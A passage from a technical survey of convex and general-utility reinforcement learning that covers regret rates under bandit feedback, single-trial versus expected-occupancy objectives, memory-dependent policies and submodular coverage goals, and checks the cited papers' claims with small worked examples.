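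### When the agent sees only a score

Under bandit feedback, the agent never sees the whole cost function, only the cost of what it did. With an ordinary cost, the agent sees the cost of each state-action pair it visits, and Moreno and colleagues again obtain a regret of about √T. For a general convex goal, they study a harder case in which the agent receives only one number per episode, F_t(d_t).

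An agent can make a crude estimate of the gradient from a single observed cost. On the fork, suppose the agent's current policy is p = 0.5, and the cost is the squared distance from the expert who goes left 70 per cent of the time. The agent plays p = 0.6 or p = 0.4 with equal probability, divides the observed cost by the shift of 0.1, and reverses the sign if it played 0.4. The result is 0.162 or −1.458. The average, −0.648, is the derivative of the cost at p = 0.5, but each estimate alone is far off, and the first has the wrong sign. Smaller shifts make the estimates noisier, while larger ones take the agent further from its current policy.

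This noise raises the regret to about T^{3/4}. With unknown transitions, the proof also requires that every action in every state lead to every other state with at least some fixed positive probability. An ordinary gridworld violates this condition because a move reaches only neighbouring squares. A second algorithm avoids the condition by adapting the size and direction of the shifts to the shape of the occupancy polytope, but the agent must know the transition probabilities. Its regret is also about T^{3/4}.

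Even this feedback gives the agent more information than it seems to, because the score depends on the expected occupancy measure, which the agent can't observe from a single run.

### Large state spaces

The guarantees so far grow with the number of states. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replace that number with the number of features. They assume that

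P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · M · ψ(s′),

where φ and ψ are known lists of features and M is an unknown matrix. With 20 features in φ and 30 in ψ, the agent has to learn 600 numbers, however many states there are.

The same structure makes the occupancy measure easy to estimate. If ω is the average of φ over the agent's visits at one step, the occupancy of (s, a) at the next step is π(a | s) · ω · M · ψ(s). The agent can then compute the shadow reward for just the pairs it needs, as long as each entry of the gradient depends on the occupancy of one pair or a few. Entropy meets this condition, but the fairness goals that combine several returns generally don't.

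In each iteration, the algorithm fits M by regression, computes the shadow reward, estimates action values with a bonus for unfamiliar features, and updates the policy. It outputs a mixture of all the policies. If every iteration collects new runs, the algorithm needs about 1/ε⁴ episodes to come within ε of the best utility. A second version collects one run per iteration and reuses all the old ones. It works backwards through each episode, using regression to predict the features that the current policy would reach, because it can't just average the features from runs that different policies produced. This lowers the requirement to about 1/ε² episodes, apart from an error that depends on the class of policies.

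For entropy, the number of states can still return through the smoothing constant, as it did for Frank-Wolfe.

### The bias from estimated returns

When the goal is a concave function f of several returns, the agent can compute its shadow reward from those returns alone, without the whole occupancy measure. Earlier algorithms by Mridul Agarwal and colleagues estimate the full transition rule and have regret guarantees for long-run averages, but estimating the rule takes a lot of computation when there are many states. A policy gradient avoids estimating the rule but has the bias described in the previous section, because the average of f′ at noisy estimates isn't f′ at the average.

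*Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that the size of this bias depends on how smooth f is. Suppose f is the logarithm, the true return is 0.5, and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The derivative, 1/J, then averages 2.083 instead of 2, a bias of 0.083. Four times as many runs halve the error in the estimate and reduce the bias to 0.020, about a quarter of its previous size. With B runs, the bias is of order 1/B.

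Now suppose f penalises only returns below a target of 0.5, with f(J) = −½ · max(0, 0.5 − J)². The true derivative at the target is zero, but the two estimates give 0.1 and 0, so their average has a bias of 0.05. Using four times as many runs only halves the bias, to 0.025. In this case, the bias falls as 1/√B, so reducing it to ε takes about 1/ε² runs in every iteration.

Their solution, multi-level Monte Carlo, usually takes a small batch but occasionally a large one. It picks a level j with probability 2^{−j}, collects 2^j runs, and uses

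f′(estimate from 1 run) + 2^j · [ f′(estimate from 2^j runs) − f′(estimate from half of them) ].

The factor 2^j cancels the probability of choosing that level, so in expectation the differences add up. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the derivative for the largest batch. If the largest batch has 8,192 runs, the method has the same bias as using 8,192 runs every time but needs only about 13 on average. The estimate is noisier, however, so the policy has to change in smaller steps.

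This lowers the total from about 1/ε⁴ runs in earlier work to about 1/ε². If f is smooth enough for the bias to decay faster, ordinary batches also need only about 1/ε² runs. Part of the gain seems to come from Ganesh and Aggarwal's sharper analysis, although they call the old rate intrinsic to existing methods. By their own lemmas, 1/ε iterations with 1/ε² runs each would be enough for those methods, for a total of 1/ε³.

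Their guarantee also assumes that changing the policy's parameters in any direction always has a noticeable effect on its actions. On the fork, the effect of changing the log-odds shrinks to zero as the policy becomes deterministic, so the agent would have to avoid such policies. The algorithm has no exploration bonus, so the guarantee relies partly on this assumption to ensure exploration.

### Which rates are the best possible?

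The table expresses each rate as the amount of data needed for an average error of ε, ignoring all other factors. The algorithms listed work with unknown transitions except where noted.

| Work | Setting | Feedback | Main assumption | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung | one stream, smooth goal | outcome vectors | every state can reach every other | 1/ε² steps |
| Cheung | one stream, goal with kinks | outcome vectors | every state can reach every other | 1/ε³ steps |
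| Moreno and colleagues | episodes, changing goal | full goal after each episode | bounded slopes | 1/ε² episodes |
| Moreno and colleagues | episodes, changing goal | one score per episode | every action can lead anywhere, or known transitions | 1/ε⁴ episodes |
| Lin and colleagues | episodes, fixed goal, new runs | states and actions | known features | 1/ε⁴ episodes |
| Lin and colleagues | episodes, fixed goal, reused runs | states and actions | known features, suitable policy class | 1/ε² episodes |
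| Ganesh and Aggarwal | discounted returns, fixed goal | sampled rewards | parameters always affect actions | 1/ε² runs |

An ordinary reward is a special case of a concave goal, so the lower bounds for ordinary reinforcement learning also apply here. No algorithm can therefore improve on 1/ε² in general, and four of the seven rows reach that rate. For goals with kinks, Cheung leaves open whether 1/ε³ is necessary. For a single score per episode, more complicated methods for general convex problems achieve a regret of √T, which would mean 1/ε² episodes, but nobody had adapted them to this setting when Moreno and colleagues wrote. The 1/ε⁴ rate of Lin and colleagues matches the best guarantee they know of for ordinary rewards when every iteration uses new runs, but that guarantee isn't a lower bound.

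An algorithm that matches the rate in ε can still be suboptimal in other respects. Moreno and colleagues call their bound for full feedback "near-optimal". With S states and A actions, it is N³S^{3/2}√(AT) times the largest slope of the goal. This matches the best possible dependence on the number of episodes and actions, but has extra factors of N and √S. With 40 steps, 100 states and 5 actions, roughly the size of their gridworld, the bound exceeds the regret of the worst possible policy until about three trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm did well after 1,000 episodes, so the bound is a poor guide to how much experience it needs in practice.

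## What changes when only one trial counts?

The occupancy measure d is an average over infinitely many runs, so it can be balanced even when every run is lopsided, as on the fork. Mutti and colleagues point out that nearly all work on convex reinforcement learning optimises this average, although people always test and use agents on a finite number of runs, often just one.

### Averaging before or after applying F

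Let d̂ be the realised occupancy, the share of time that the agent spends in each state on one run. Its expected value is d. There are then two ways to score a policy:

- The expected-occupancy objective, F(E[d̂]), averages the visits over all possible runs and then applies F. All the methods so far have used this objective, apart from Cheung's, which score one unbroken stream.
- The single-trial objective, E[F(d̂)], applies F to each run and then averages the scores.

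For a fixed reward the two are equal, because r · E[d̂] = E[r · d̂]. For a concave F, Jensen's inequality says that the second is never larger:

E[F(d̂)] ≤ F(E[d̂]).

If F is differentiable, this follows from its tangent plane at d. The graph lies below the plane, so F(d̂) ≤ F(d) + ∇F(d) · (d̂ − d), and the last term averages to zero over the runs. Mutti and colleagues print the inequality in reverse, which is correct for a convex cost but not for the utilities they maximise. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023), a longer journal version, gives the inequality in the direction that holds for concave functions.

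On the fork, every run stays in one room, so the single-trial objective is 0.325 nats for every p and no longer favors a coin toss. The preference returns if we pool the visits from several independent runs before taking the entropy. With a coin toss on each run, the expected entropy is 0.637 for two runs, 0.901 for ten and 0.944 for a hundred, approaching the 0.949 of the expected-occupancy objective. An agent that always goes left stays at 0.325 however many runs we pool.

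### When the agent needs a memory

The agent can't correct a lopsided run on the fork, but it can in other environments. Suppose a hub has two side rooms, and the agent has four steps: hub, room, hub, room. If it visits each room once, it spends half its time in the hub and a quarter in each room, which gives an entropy of 1.040 nats. If it visits the same room twice, the entropy is 0.693 nats.

An agent that tosses a fair coin at each visit to the hub repeats a room half the time, so it averages 0.866. No other stationary policy does better. Yet it has the same expected occupancy as an agent that alternates, so both score 1.040 under the expected-occupancy objective. This is a small version of the example that opens *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022), in which an agent between two rooms has just enough time to explore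 both.

Here a clock is enough, because the agent can go left at the first visit to the hub and right at the second without remembering anything. Now suppose the agent starts in L or R with equal probability, walks to the hub, chooses a room, and returns to the hub. A clock no longer helps, because the agent always makes its choice at the same time. An agent without memory that goes left with probability q repeats its starting room with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2, so it averages 0.866 for every q. An agent that remembers where it started can pick the other room and score 1.040 every time.

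A policy that uses the past in this way is called history-dependent, or non-Markovian. The single-trial objective always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and history-dependent. With the expected-occupancy objective, by contrast, memory doesn't help and the agent often has to randomise.

Mutti and colleagues' further claim, that the best policy without memory must randomise wherever the best action depends on the past, is too strong. If the agent starts in L nine times out of ten, the best policy without memory always goes right and scores 1.005, which is still below 1.040. A policy with a clock never needs to randomise. It makes each decision at most once in a run, so the expected score is linear in the action probabilities at each time step, and some single action is at least as good as any random mix. The formula in both papers for how much a memoryless agent loses relies on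 Mutti and colleagues' claim, but the hub example shows that memory can help without using that claim.

### How much can the wrong objective cost?

Suppose a designer optimises the expected-occupancy objective and then judges the agent on n pooled runs. Let L be a bound on how fast F changes, so that |F(x) − F(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. For runs of T steps in an environment with S states, Mutti and colleagues prove that, compared with the best policy for n runs, the designer loses at most

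4LT · √(2S · log(4T/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The loss therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, but the constants are very loose. Two occupancy measures can never differ by more than 2 in total, so the loss can't exceed 2L. For the hub, with T = 4, S = 3 and δ = 0.1, the formula falls below 2L only after about 1,950 runs. Their argument also supports a stronger bound. It limits the loss to 2L times the expected distance between the realised and the expected occupancy, and that distance is at most √(S/n). The resulting bound, 2L√(S/n), needs neither T nor δ and falls below 2L for the hub at the fourth run. Neither formula improves on 2L for a single run, so only examples can show how large the loss can be there.

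The paper uses three environments, each with two or three states and known transitions. For the expected-occupancy objective, the researchers solved the convex program over the polytope and converted the solution into a stationary policy. For the single-trial objective, they used dynamic programming over histories. They ran each policy 1,000 times.

| Goal | Steps per run | Result of the single-trial policy |
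|---|---|---|
| State entropy | 6 | even visits on every run |
| Tail risk (worst 40 per cent) | 5 | clearly better on average |
| Matching an expert's shares of 1/3 and 2/3 | 12 | exact match on every run |

In each case, the stationary policy produced poor runs with positive probability. But in the entropy and imitation tests, the single-trial policy reached the highest possible utility on every run, so its expected occupancy is also optimal and the two objectives share an optimum. The other agent did worse because the conversion to a stationary policy discarded the order of the visits.

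The tail-risk test is harder to interpret. A safe state gives a reward of 1, a risky state gives 10, and a third state gives 0. The paper defines the utility as the average of r · d over its worst 40 per cent of cases, but for one realised occupancy r · d is a single number. The worst cases must therefore be steps or runs, and the formula doesn't specify which.

Two further tests in the 2022 entropy paper show that the amount of memory an agent needs depends on the environment. In a three-state version of the hub, with runs of nine steps, the agent needs to remember only the last state it came from. In River Swim, where the agent moves against a current to reach the far end, it has to balance its visits to the earlier states once it arrives, and any memory shorter than the whole run reduces performance.

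### Histories as states

One can find the best history-dependent policy by solving a history-extended MDP, in which each state is an entire history of the original environment. Each action adds one step to the history. The reward is zero until the last step, when the agent receives F(d̂) for the completed run. This makes the single-trial objective an ordinary expected return with a fixed reward, so the Bellman equation holds again and some deterministic policy is optimal.

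The drawback is that the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. With ten states and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences of states. If F depends only on undiscounted visit counts, the agent needs to track only those counts and its current state, not the order of its visits. There are about 10 million ways to divide 20 steps among ten states, far fewer than the number of sequences, but this count still grows quickly with the number of states.

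No fast algorithm is likely to find the best policy for single-trial entropy in every case. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm solving it in time polynomial in the problem's size would yield polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that have none known. Their proof starts from a standard logic puzzle and passes through problems with hidden states. One step turns the best history-dependent policy into a memoryless one by averaging its actions over the histories that lead to each state. As they describe it, this step doesn't always return the best memoryless policy. For the hub with the nine-in-ten start, it gives a policy that goes right with probability 0.9 and scores 0.977, while always going right scores 1.005.

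The conclusion is still correct and has a shorter proof. In a deterministic environment with S states and runs of S steps, entropy reaches its maximum of log S only if the agent visits every state exactly once. Deciding whether such a path exists is the Hamiltonian path problem, which is NP-hard.

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, give a similarly direct proof for discounted visits and a smooth convex cost. They start from the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target k. The agent goes through the numbers one at a time, choosing whether to include each, and the cost is (sum − k)².

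With the numbers 3 and 5 and a target of 4, no subset adds up to the target, so the lowest possible cost on one run is 1. The problem is trivial under the expected-occupancy objective, because including each number with probability 1/2 makes the expected sum exactly 4 and the cost zero. On a real run, that policy produces a sum of 0, 3, 5 or 8, and its average cost over many runs is 8.5.

Learning from experience is less of an obstacle than computation. Mutti and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities and receives only the score F(d̂) at the end of each run. They make two assumptions:

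- F is linearly realisable, meaning that F(d̂) = w · φ(d̂), where φ is a known list of m features and w is an unknown vector of weights with length at most B.
- A planning oracle returns the best history-dependent policy for any environment the agent describes to it.

The algorithm estimates the transitions from visit counts, fits w by regression, and asks the oracle for a policy that is optimal under optimistic estimates of both. Its total regret after N runs is at most of order

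m^{7/2} · B^{3/2} · T² · S · √(AN),

where A is the number of actions. The average loss per run thus falls as 1/√N, the same rate as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The first assumption is mild, because designers usually know F and can take it as the only feature. The bound is then T²S√(AN), which the journal version compares with a best possible rate of √(TSAN) for ordinary rewards. For runs of ten steps in nine states, the difference is a factor of about 95. The second assumption carries most of the weight, since it supplies the solution to an NP-hard problem after every run.

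### Does a longer run close the gap?

Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024) show in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* that the difference between the objectives can persist over an infinite horizon, depending on how we count visits and on the environment. Mutti and colleagues suggest that the difference fades, as one might expect if a long enough run evens itself out. Santos and colleagues credit Derman with first noticing, in a 1970 book, that the two objectives differ for long-run averages, though the book gave no examples.

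With discounted visits, the gap generally remains. Suppose f is a strongly convex cost with constant c, a measure of its minimum curvature. Then, for K independent runs,

E[f(average of the K realised occupancies)] − f(d) ≥ (c/2K) · Σ_{s,a} Var[d̂(s, a)].

Their example is the fork with f(d) = Σ_s d(s)², for which c = 2 and the bound is exact if we count states only. At p = 1/2, f is 0.82 for one run and 0.415 for the expected occupancy. The gap of 0.405 shrinks to 0.0405 with ten runs. Making the runs longer doesn't reduce the gap, because the discount gives nearly all the weight to the early steps.

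For long-run averages, the answer depends on whether the environment is unichain. In a unichain environment, every deterministic stationary policy eventually settles into the same group of states wherever it starts, and keeps revisiting them. The share of time in each state then converges to the same value on every run, so the two objectives agree for every stationary policy and every bounded, continuous F. The fork isn't unichain because a run ends up in either L or R for good, so the gap remains however long the run lasts.

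A little noise can change this. If the agent at the fork had a 1 per cent chance at every step of being sent back to the start, it would toss its coin about once every hundred steps and, over a long run, divide its time evenly. With a discount of 0.9, though, most of the weight falls on the first ten steps or so, and in nine runs out of ten the agent would not be sent back in that time. When Santos and colleagues added random jumps to three small environments, they also found that the gap vanished for long-run averages but persisted for discounted visits.

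### Planning during the run

An agent that will have only one run needs a good action for the history it is in, not a policy for every possible history. Mutti and colleagues suggested tree search to find that action, and Santos and colleagues developed the idea for discounted visits.

Their method replaces the history with a running occupancy o. At time t, the agent adds γ^t to the entry for its current state and action. Together, o and the current state contain everything that affects the final cost and what can happen next. With a discount such as 0.9, no two histories have the same o, so the number of states stays the same. But a vector that changes in one entry per step is easier to handle than a growing list.

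The agent also has to truncate the horizon. If it optimises only the first H steps, it loses at most an extra 8Lγ^H, which is about 0.0002L for γ = 0.9 and H = 100.

Before each action, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in many game-playing programs, to simulate possible futures from its current state and the occupancy accumulated so far. It runs more simulations of the actions that look promising, takes the best action found, observes what happens, and searches again. With unlimited simulations, it finds the optimal action at every step.

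Santos and colleagues tested tree search, with 4,000 simulations per step, in small invented environments and three standard ones: Frozen Lake, Taxi and a gridded version of MountainCar. They compared it with random actions and with the optimal stationary policy for the expected-occupancy objective, using ten runs per setting. Tree search had the lowest cost in eight of the nine settings and tied with the stationary policy in the ninth, imitation in Taxi. For imitation in Frozen Lake, its average cost was 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the stationary policy. For entropy in the same environment, the average cost was 0.40 for tree search, 0.48 for the stationary policy and 0.51 for random actions.

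These results make a good case for tree search when a simulator is available, but they don't separate the benefit of the new objective from the benefit of memory, because the stationary policy had neither. A policy with a short memory would have been a useful third comparison. Mutti and colleagues propose several, including a window over the last few states, a recurrent neural network, and a vector of recent visits that gives less weight to older ones. The running occupancy also needs an entry for every state-action pair, which rules out large environments unless it can be compressed.

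### One robot or a fleet

Mutti and colleagues give the example of a robot that trains in a simulator and then performs in the real world, often on a single run. If it has to inspect both side rooms in that run, the single-trial objective is the right one, and the robot should remember where it has been. F(d) would overstate such a robot's performance, since by Jensen's inequality the average run can only be worse.

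Optimizing the single-trial objective can also lead to a poor choice of policy. The expert at the fork goes left 70 per cent of the time. With squared distance as the cost, a robot that copies this expert exactly has an expected-occupancy cost of zero, but its average cost on a single run is 0.340. A robot that always goes left has an average single-run cost of 0.146, so it scores better despite having none of the expert's variety. If that variety matters, the designer should compare the expert with many runs taken together.

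For a fleet whose visits count together, the expected-occupancy objective is a good approximation. The journal version works out what the best policy looks like for a moderate number of runs, which depends on what the robots can tell one another:

- If one robot makes the runs in sequence and remembers them, they amount to one long run. At the fork, it can take the rooms in turn, which covers both with certainty.
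- If several robots run at once and communicate, they act as a single agent, and a deterministic plan is again optimal. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots.
- If they run copies of the same policy and can't communicate, they may have to randomise. Two such robots at the fork do best with a coin toss each, which averages 0.637.

Randomness in the environment can sometimes replace the coin. In one of the paper's examples, a robot chooses between an action that always leads to the same new state and one that usually leads to either of two others but may leave the robot where it is. A single robot should take the reliable action to avoid staying put, while several robots should take the unpredictable one if it rarely fails, because it spreads them out.

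The right objective depends on whether the robots' visits can be pooled, as well as on how many robots there are. A hundred robots mapping one building can share the work, and the owner cares about their pooled visits. If a hundred robots each clean a different home, their average coverage can be just as even while half of them never leave the kitchen, so each household needs a robot that does well on the single-trial objective.

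## What if the goal is not concave?

The guarantees for Frank-Wolfe, the duality game and policy gradients all require F to be concave in the occupancy measure d, but many goals don't meet this condition. The goal of photographing as much of a building as possible on one run isn't a function of d, although it has structure that algorithms can use. Other goals are smooth functions of d with several peaks, and most of the earlier guarantees fail for them.

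### Diminishing returns

Suppose a robot with a camera moves along a corridor of numbered cells. From any position it sees its own cell and the cell on either side, and its score is the number of different cells it sees during the run. The value of visiting position 5, from which it sees cells 4, 5 and 6, depends on where it has been:

| Positions already visited | New cells seen from position 5 |
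|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 |

Coverage is a submodular function, which means that each addition is worth less the more the agent has already collected. Formally, F assigns a number to every set of visits, where a visit is a pair of a state and a time step. F is submodular if, whenever A is a subset of B and v is a visit outside B,

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B).

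Each side is the marginal gain of v. F is also monotone if no marginal gain is negative.

No additive reward can reproduce these scores, even one that changes with time. One visit to position 5 is worth 3 whether it happens at step 1 or step 2, so the reward there must be 3 at each step. Staying there for both steps then earns 6, but the robot has still seen only three cells. A robot that maximises this reward can therefore stand still, because that earns as much as exploring.

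We could still reward the robot for following one particular good path, but Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) point out in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* that finding such a reward is as hard as solving the original problem.

Expected coverage depends on whole runs, not just on the expected occupancy d. In the previous section's hub with two side rooms, an agent that alternates between the rooms always sees all three places. An agent that tosses a coin at each visit to the hub has the same expected occupancy but sees only 2.5 places on average. Coverage is therefore a single-trial objective. *Global Reinforcement Learning* (De Santi, Prajapat and Krause, 2024) shows that every single-trial objective is a set function of the visits on a run, because those visits determine the run's realised occupancy.

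The entropy of the visits so far is not submodular, although both papers list state entropy as submodular. A second visit to room L adds nothing to a run that has visited L once and nowhere else, but it adds 0.111 nats if the run has also spent three steps in R. The gain grows as the run gets longer, which submodularity rules out. The function becomes submodular if we divide the visit counts by the full length of the run, even for partial runs, and the scores of complete runs stay the same. It still isn't monotone, because further visits to a room lower the score once that room takes up more than about 37 per cent of the run.

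### Why even a rough answer is hard

If the robot could jump to any position at every step, it could follow a greedy rule and always choose the visit with the largest marginal gain. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that this rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible value for any monotone submodular function. The guarantee does not hold for a robot that has to travel. It might enter a dead end to see three new cells and then have no time left to explore a large hall in the other direction.

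Prajapat and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can replace the greedy guarantee with another constant, even when transitions are deterministic and known. If OPT is the best possible value, then for any γ > 0 no polynomial-time algorithm can always achieve

OPT / (log OPT)^{1−γ}

up to a constant factor, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The share that an algorithm can guarantee therefore shrinks towards zero as the problem grows. For concave functions of d, by contrast, a solver can get as close to the optimum as we like in polynomial time.

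The proof starts from the problem of connecting a root node in a network to at least one node from each of k groups, using edges with the smallest total length. Suppose an efficient algorithm could always find a walk that reaches at least 1/α as many groups as the best walk of the same length. Repeating it on the groups still missing would reach all of them after about α · log k walks, with a total length about α · log k times the minimum. Earlier work had shown that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a total length much below log² k times the minimum, so α can't be much below log k. A walk through a network is also a run in a deterministic environment, with nodes as states and edges as actions.

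This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out good performance in ordinary buildings. The history-extended MDP would also restore an additive reward, but its number of states grows exponentially, as described in the previous section.

### A policy gradient on marginal gains

The algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues, SubPO, rewards each visit with its marginal gain. If the camera robot visits positions 3, 4 and 5, the gains are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to the five cells it has seen. In general, the gains along a run τ add up to F(τ), apart from the value of the starting state. The policy gradient is

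∇J = E[ Σ_i ∇log π(a_i | s_i) · ( Σ_{j≥i} gain_{j+1} − b_i ) ],

where gain_{j+1} is the marginal gain of the state that the agent reaches after action j. Each action gets credit only for the gains that follow it. The baseline b_i is a number that may depend on the run so far, and subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the average.

Prajapat and colleagues describe this as greedily maximising marginal gains, but the inner sum includes all later gains, not only the next one. The formula holds for any set function, submodular or not. The agent can compute every gain from its own run, so it doesn't need to estimate d, which a shadow reward would require.

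SubPO has a strong guarantee in environments that nearly let the agent jump to any state. For each state, one action must lead there from anywhere with probability 1 − ε, and to a random other state otherwise. If the policy depends only on the time step, the expected score is submodular in a continuous sense, meaning that raising one action probability helps less when the others are higher. Every stationary point has at least half the best value, and a variant of Frank-Wolfe achieves 1 − 1/e of the best value. The condition holds in few environments where the agent has to move around.

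The other guarantee applies to any environment but depends on the curvature of F:

c = 1 − min over v of [ gain of v when everything else is already in the set / F({v}) ].

F is additive if its curvature c is 0, and some visit can add nothing if c is 1. Prajapat and colleagues state that SubPO achieves at least 1 − c of the best value. Coverage has a curvature of 1, because a return visit adds nothing, so the guarantee is zero for the goal that motivates the method. If a return visit added a tenth as much as the first, c would be 0.9 and the guarantee would be 10 per cent.

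Even where this guarantee is above zero, it is no reason to prefer SubPO to an additive reward, which can achieve the same guarantee. Suppose the reward for each visit is the value that visit would have alone. The total reward is at least F, and F is at least 1 − c times the total, so the best policy for this additive reward achieves at least 1 − c of the optimum. The proof for SubPO also wrongly assumes that if no small change to a policy improves F, none improves the additive reward either. This assumption fails when overlap makes different actions best for the two objectives.

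The evidence for SubPO comes mainly from experiments. Prajapat and colleagues compared three agents in gridworlds with 900 states and 40-step episodes: SubPO with a policy that sees only the current state, SubPO with a policy that sees the whole history, and a standard policy gradient with the additive reward. They did 20 runs in each of ten environments. In one task, based on data on gorilla nests in Cameroon's Kagwene sanctuary, a drone had to cover areas with many nests. The additive agent stayed over a dense area and collected the same reward repeatedly, while both versions of SubPO moved on. The version without memory learned from fewer samples and did about as well as the version with memory.

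Memory mattered more in a building with two rooms joined by a corridor. The agent started in the middle and had just enough time to cover both rooms. A policy that takes the time step as input can do this by following a fixed route, but SubPO without memory mostly explored one side. With the history as input, it learned to visit the other room too. So memory can make a good policy easier to learn even when a policy without memory could do as well.

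SubPO also worked in continuous tasks. A simulated racing car with a six-dimensional state learned to complete a track with 13 turns when it was rewarded for the area of track it had seen and penalized for hitting the walls. A four-legged robot learned to walk around a square 40 units wide. In both tasks, the additive agent learned to stay where it was. These results show that marginal gains can train large policies, but the additive agent is a weak baseline because it earns full reward for every return visit. A comparison with the exploration methods from earlier sections would better test whether submodular rewards are worth using.

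### Turning one goal into a sequence of rewards

De Santi and colleagues use a planner instead of a policy gradient, as Frank-Wolfe does, and assume that the transitions are known. In a deterministic environment, their algorithm, GTO, starts with any path and repeats three steps:

1. List the visits on the current path, followed by all other possible visits in any order.
2. Give each visit a reward equal to its marginal gain over the visits before it on the list.
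3. Find the best path for these rewards.

These rewards are a semi-gradient of F, the counterpart for set functions of a tangent line. On the current path, the gains add up to exactly F. On any other path, each visit has at least as many predecessors on the list as it has among the path's own visits, so its reward can only understate its real gain. The sum of the rewards is therefore a lower bound on F, and

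F(new path) ≥ rewards on new path ≥ rewards on current path = F(current path).

The score never falls, so the algorithm can move all the way to the new path. Frank-Wolfe has to move only part of the way because the tangent plane of a concave function lies above the graph and can overestimate the score.

GTO can still stop too early. Suppose the camera robot starts at position 4 and has two moves, each left, right or stay. Its current path is to stay and then go right, which shows it four cells. Going left twice would show it five. If "position 3 at step 1" comes first among the new visits on the list, it gets a reward of 1 for cell 2, and "position 2 at step 2" gets 1 for cell 1. The left path then scores 5, and the planner finds it. But if "position 3 at step 2" comes earlier on the list, it gets the reward for cell 2 instead. "Position 3 at step 1" is then worth nothing, and the left path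 scores only 4, the same as the current one. The remaining visits to the right are worth at most 1 in total, so the algorithm finds no improvement and stops.

A better order of states helps GTO, as De Santi and colleagues show with an example in a 10 × 10 grid where the agent sees a 2 × 2 block from each of 31 positions. With an arbitrary order, GTO covered 56 cells. When each next state in the list was the one that added the most, it covered 64, which is the maximum because the first view covers four cells and each of the 30 moves can add at most two.

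The same scheme handles supermodular goals, in which each addition is worth more when the agent has already collected more. De Santi and colleagues give the example of molecular design, where certain atoms are valuable only in combination. A visit on the current path is rewarded with its marginal gain over the rest of the path, and any other visit with what it would be worth alone. These rewards plus a constant again give a lower bound on the goal. If a goal is the sum of a submodular part and a supermodular part, the algorithm adds the bounds for the two parts. Every set function can be decomposed this way, though finding the decomposition may be difficult.

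Goals that depend strongly on combinations of items are a problem, however. Suppose the agent earns 1 for collecting both a key and a chest, and nothing for either alone. If the current path contains neither, each gets a reward of zero, so planning with these rewards does not favor paths that collect them.

When transitions are random, a second algorithm, GPO, averages the rewards over sampled runs of the current policy. The average is still a lower bound, but it may not equal F at the current policy, because the rewards built around one run can understate the value of another. The score may therefore fall, and the algorithm stops when the score no longer rises.

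De Santi and colleagues prove guarantees for GPO after a single round. For monotone submodular goals, it achieves at least 1 − c of the best value. For monotone supermodular goals, the curvature k compares what a visit is worth alone with its gain when everything else is present:

k = 1 − min over v of [ F({v}) / gain of v when everything else is already in the set ].

The loss is then at most (2k − k²)/(1 − k) times the best value, which is 21 per cent for k = 0.1 but exceeds 100 per cent once k passes about 0.38. Here too, rewarding each visit with the value it has on its own gives a better guarantee. The sum of these values lies between (1 − k)F and F, so the best policy for this additive reward loses at most a fraction k of the best value. We could start GTO from that policy's path and keep this guarantee, because GTO never lowers the score.

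They also state that, for every k, some mixed goals can't be approximated to better than 1 − k unless P = NP. The reward in their proof isn't supermodular, though, because a return visit adds nothing. The conclusion still holds under the stronger assumption behind the earlier theorem, because adding a tiny supermodular term to a hard coverage problem leaves it just as hard.

In the experiments, GTO and GPO did much better than their guarantees. The main tests used a grid of 400 states with runs of 8 to 20 steps, repeated 20 times. When choosing where to measure an unknown function, GTO clearly beat the best policy for the additive reward and came close to the best history-dependent policy. It also beat the additive policy at covering the grid while avoiding unsafe squares. In smaller deterministic tests, it matched the optimum for coverage and for combinations of states, although the curvature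 bounds give no guarantee for these goals. But the researchers could compute the optimum only for short runs, which may also be easier.

*Scalable Submodular Policy Optimization via Pruned Submodularity Graph* (2025) uses another tool from submodular optimisation, the submodularity graph, to scale up. The graph records how much one element adds once another is in the set, so an algorithm can discard redundant elements before it starts to optimise.

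### Smooth goals with several peaks

If F is a smooth function of d but isn't concave, the shadow reward still gives the right direction for each policy gradient step, because the chain rule doesn't depend on concavity. Barakat and colleagues prove that PG-OMA, their policy gradient method with a fitted occupancy model, reaches a point where the gradient is small whether or not F is concave. But without hidden convexity, that point may be far from the best one. They prefer the name "general utilities" to "convex reinforcement learning" partly because they think many applications involve nonconcave goals.

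On the fork, let p be the probability of going left and let the utility be

F = p² + (1 − p)² + p/2.

This rewards the agent for specialising and adds a bonus for going left. The slope is 4p − 1.5, which is negative below p = 0.375 and positive above it. An agent that starts at p = 0.3 therefore ends up always going right, with a utility of 1, while one that starts at p = 0.4 ends up always going left, with a utility of 1.5. Neither agent can then improve its policy with small changes.

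This utility is convex, and a convex function over a polytope reaches its maximum at some corner. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal, but there may be exponentially many corners to compare. Learning skills by maximising mutual information, a common objective, also means maximising a convex function, as the next section explains.

The duality game survives in a weaker form. The Fenchel conjugate f* is always convex, even if the cost f isn't, so Zahavy and colleagues point out that the same algorithm can solve the game for any f. What it minimises is the convex envelope, the highest convex function that lies nowhere above f. This gives a bracket around the lowest achievable cost:

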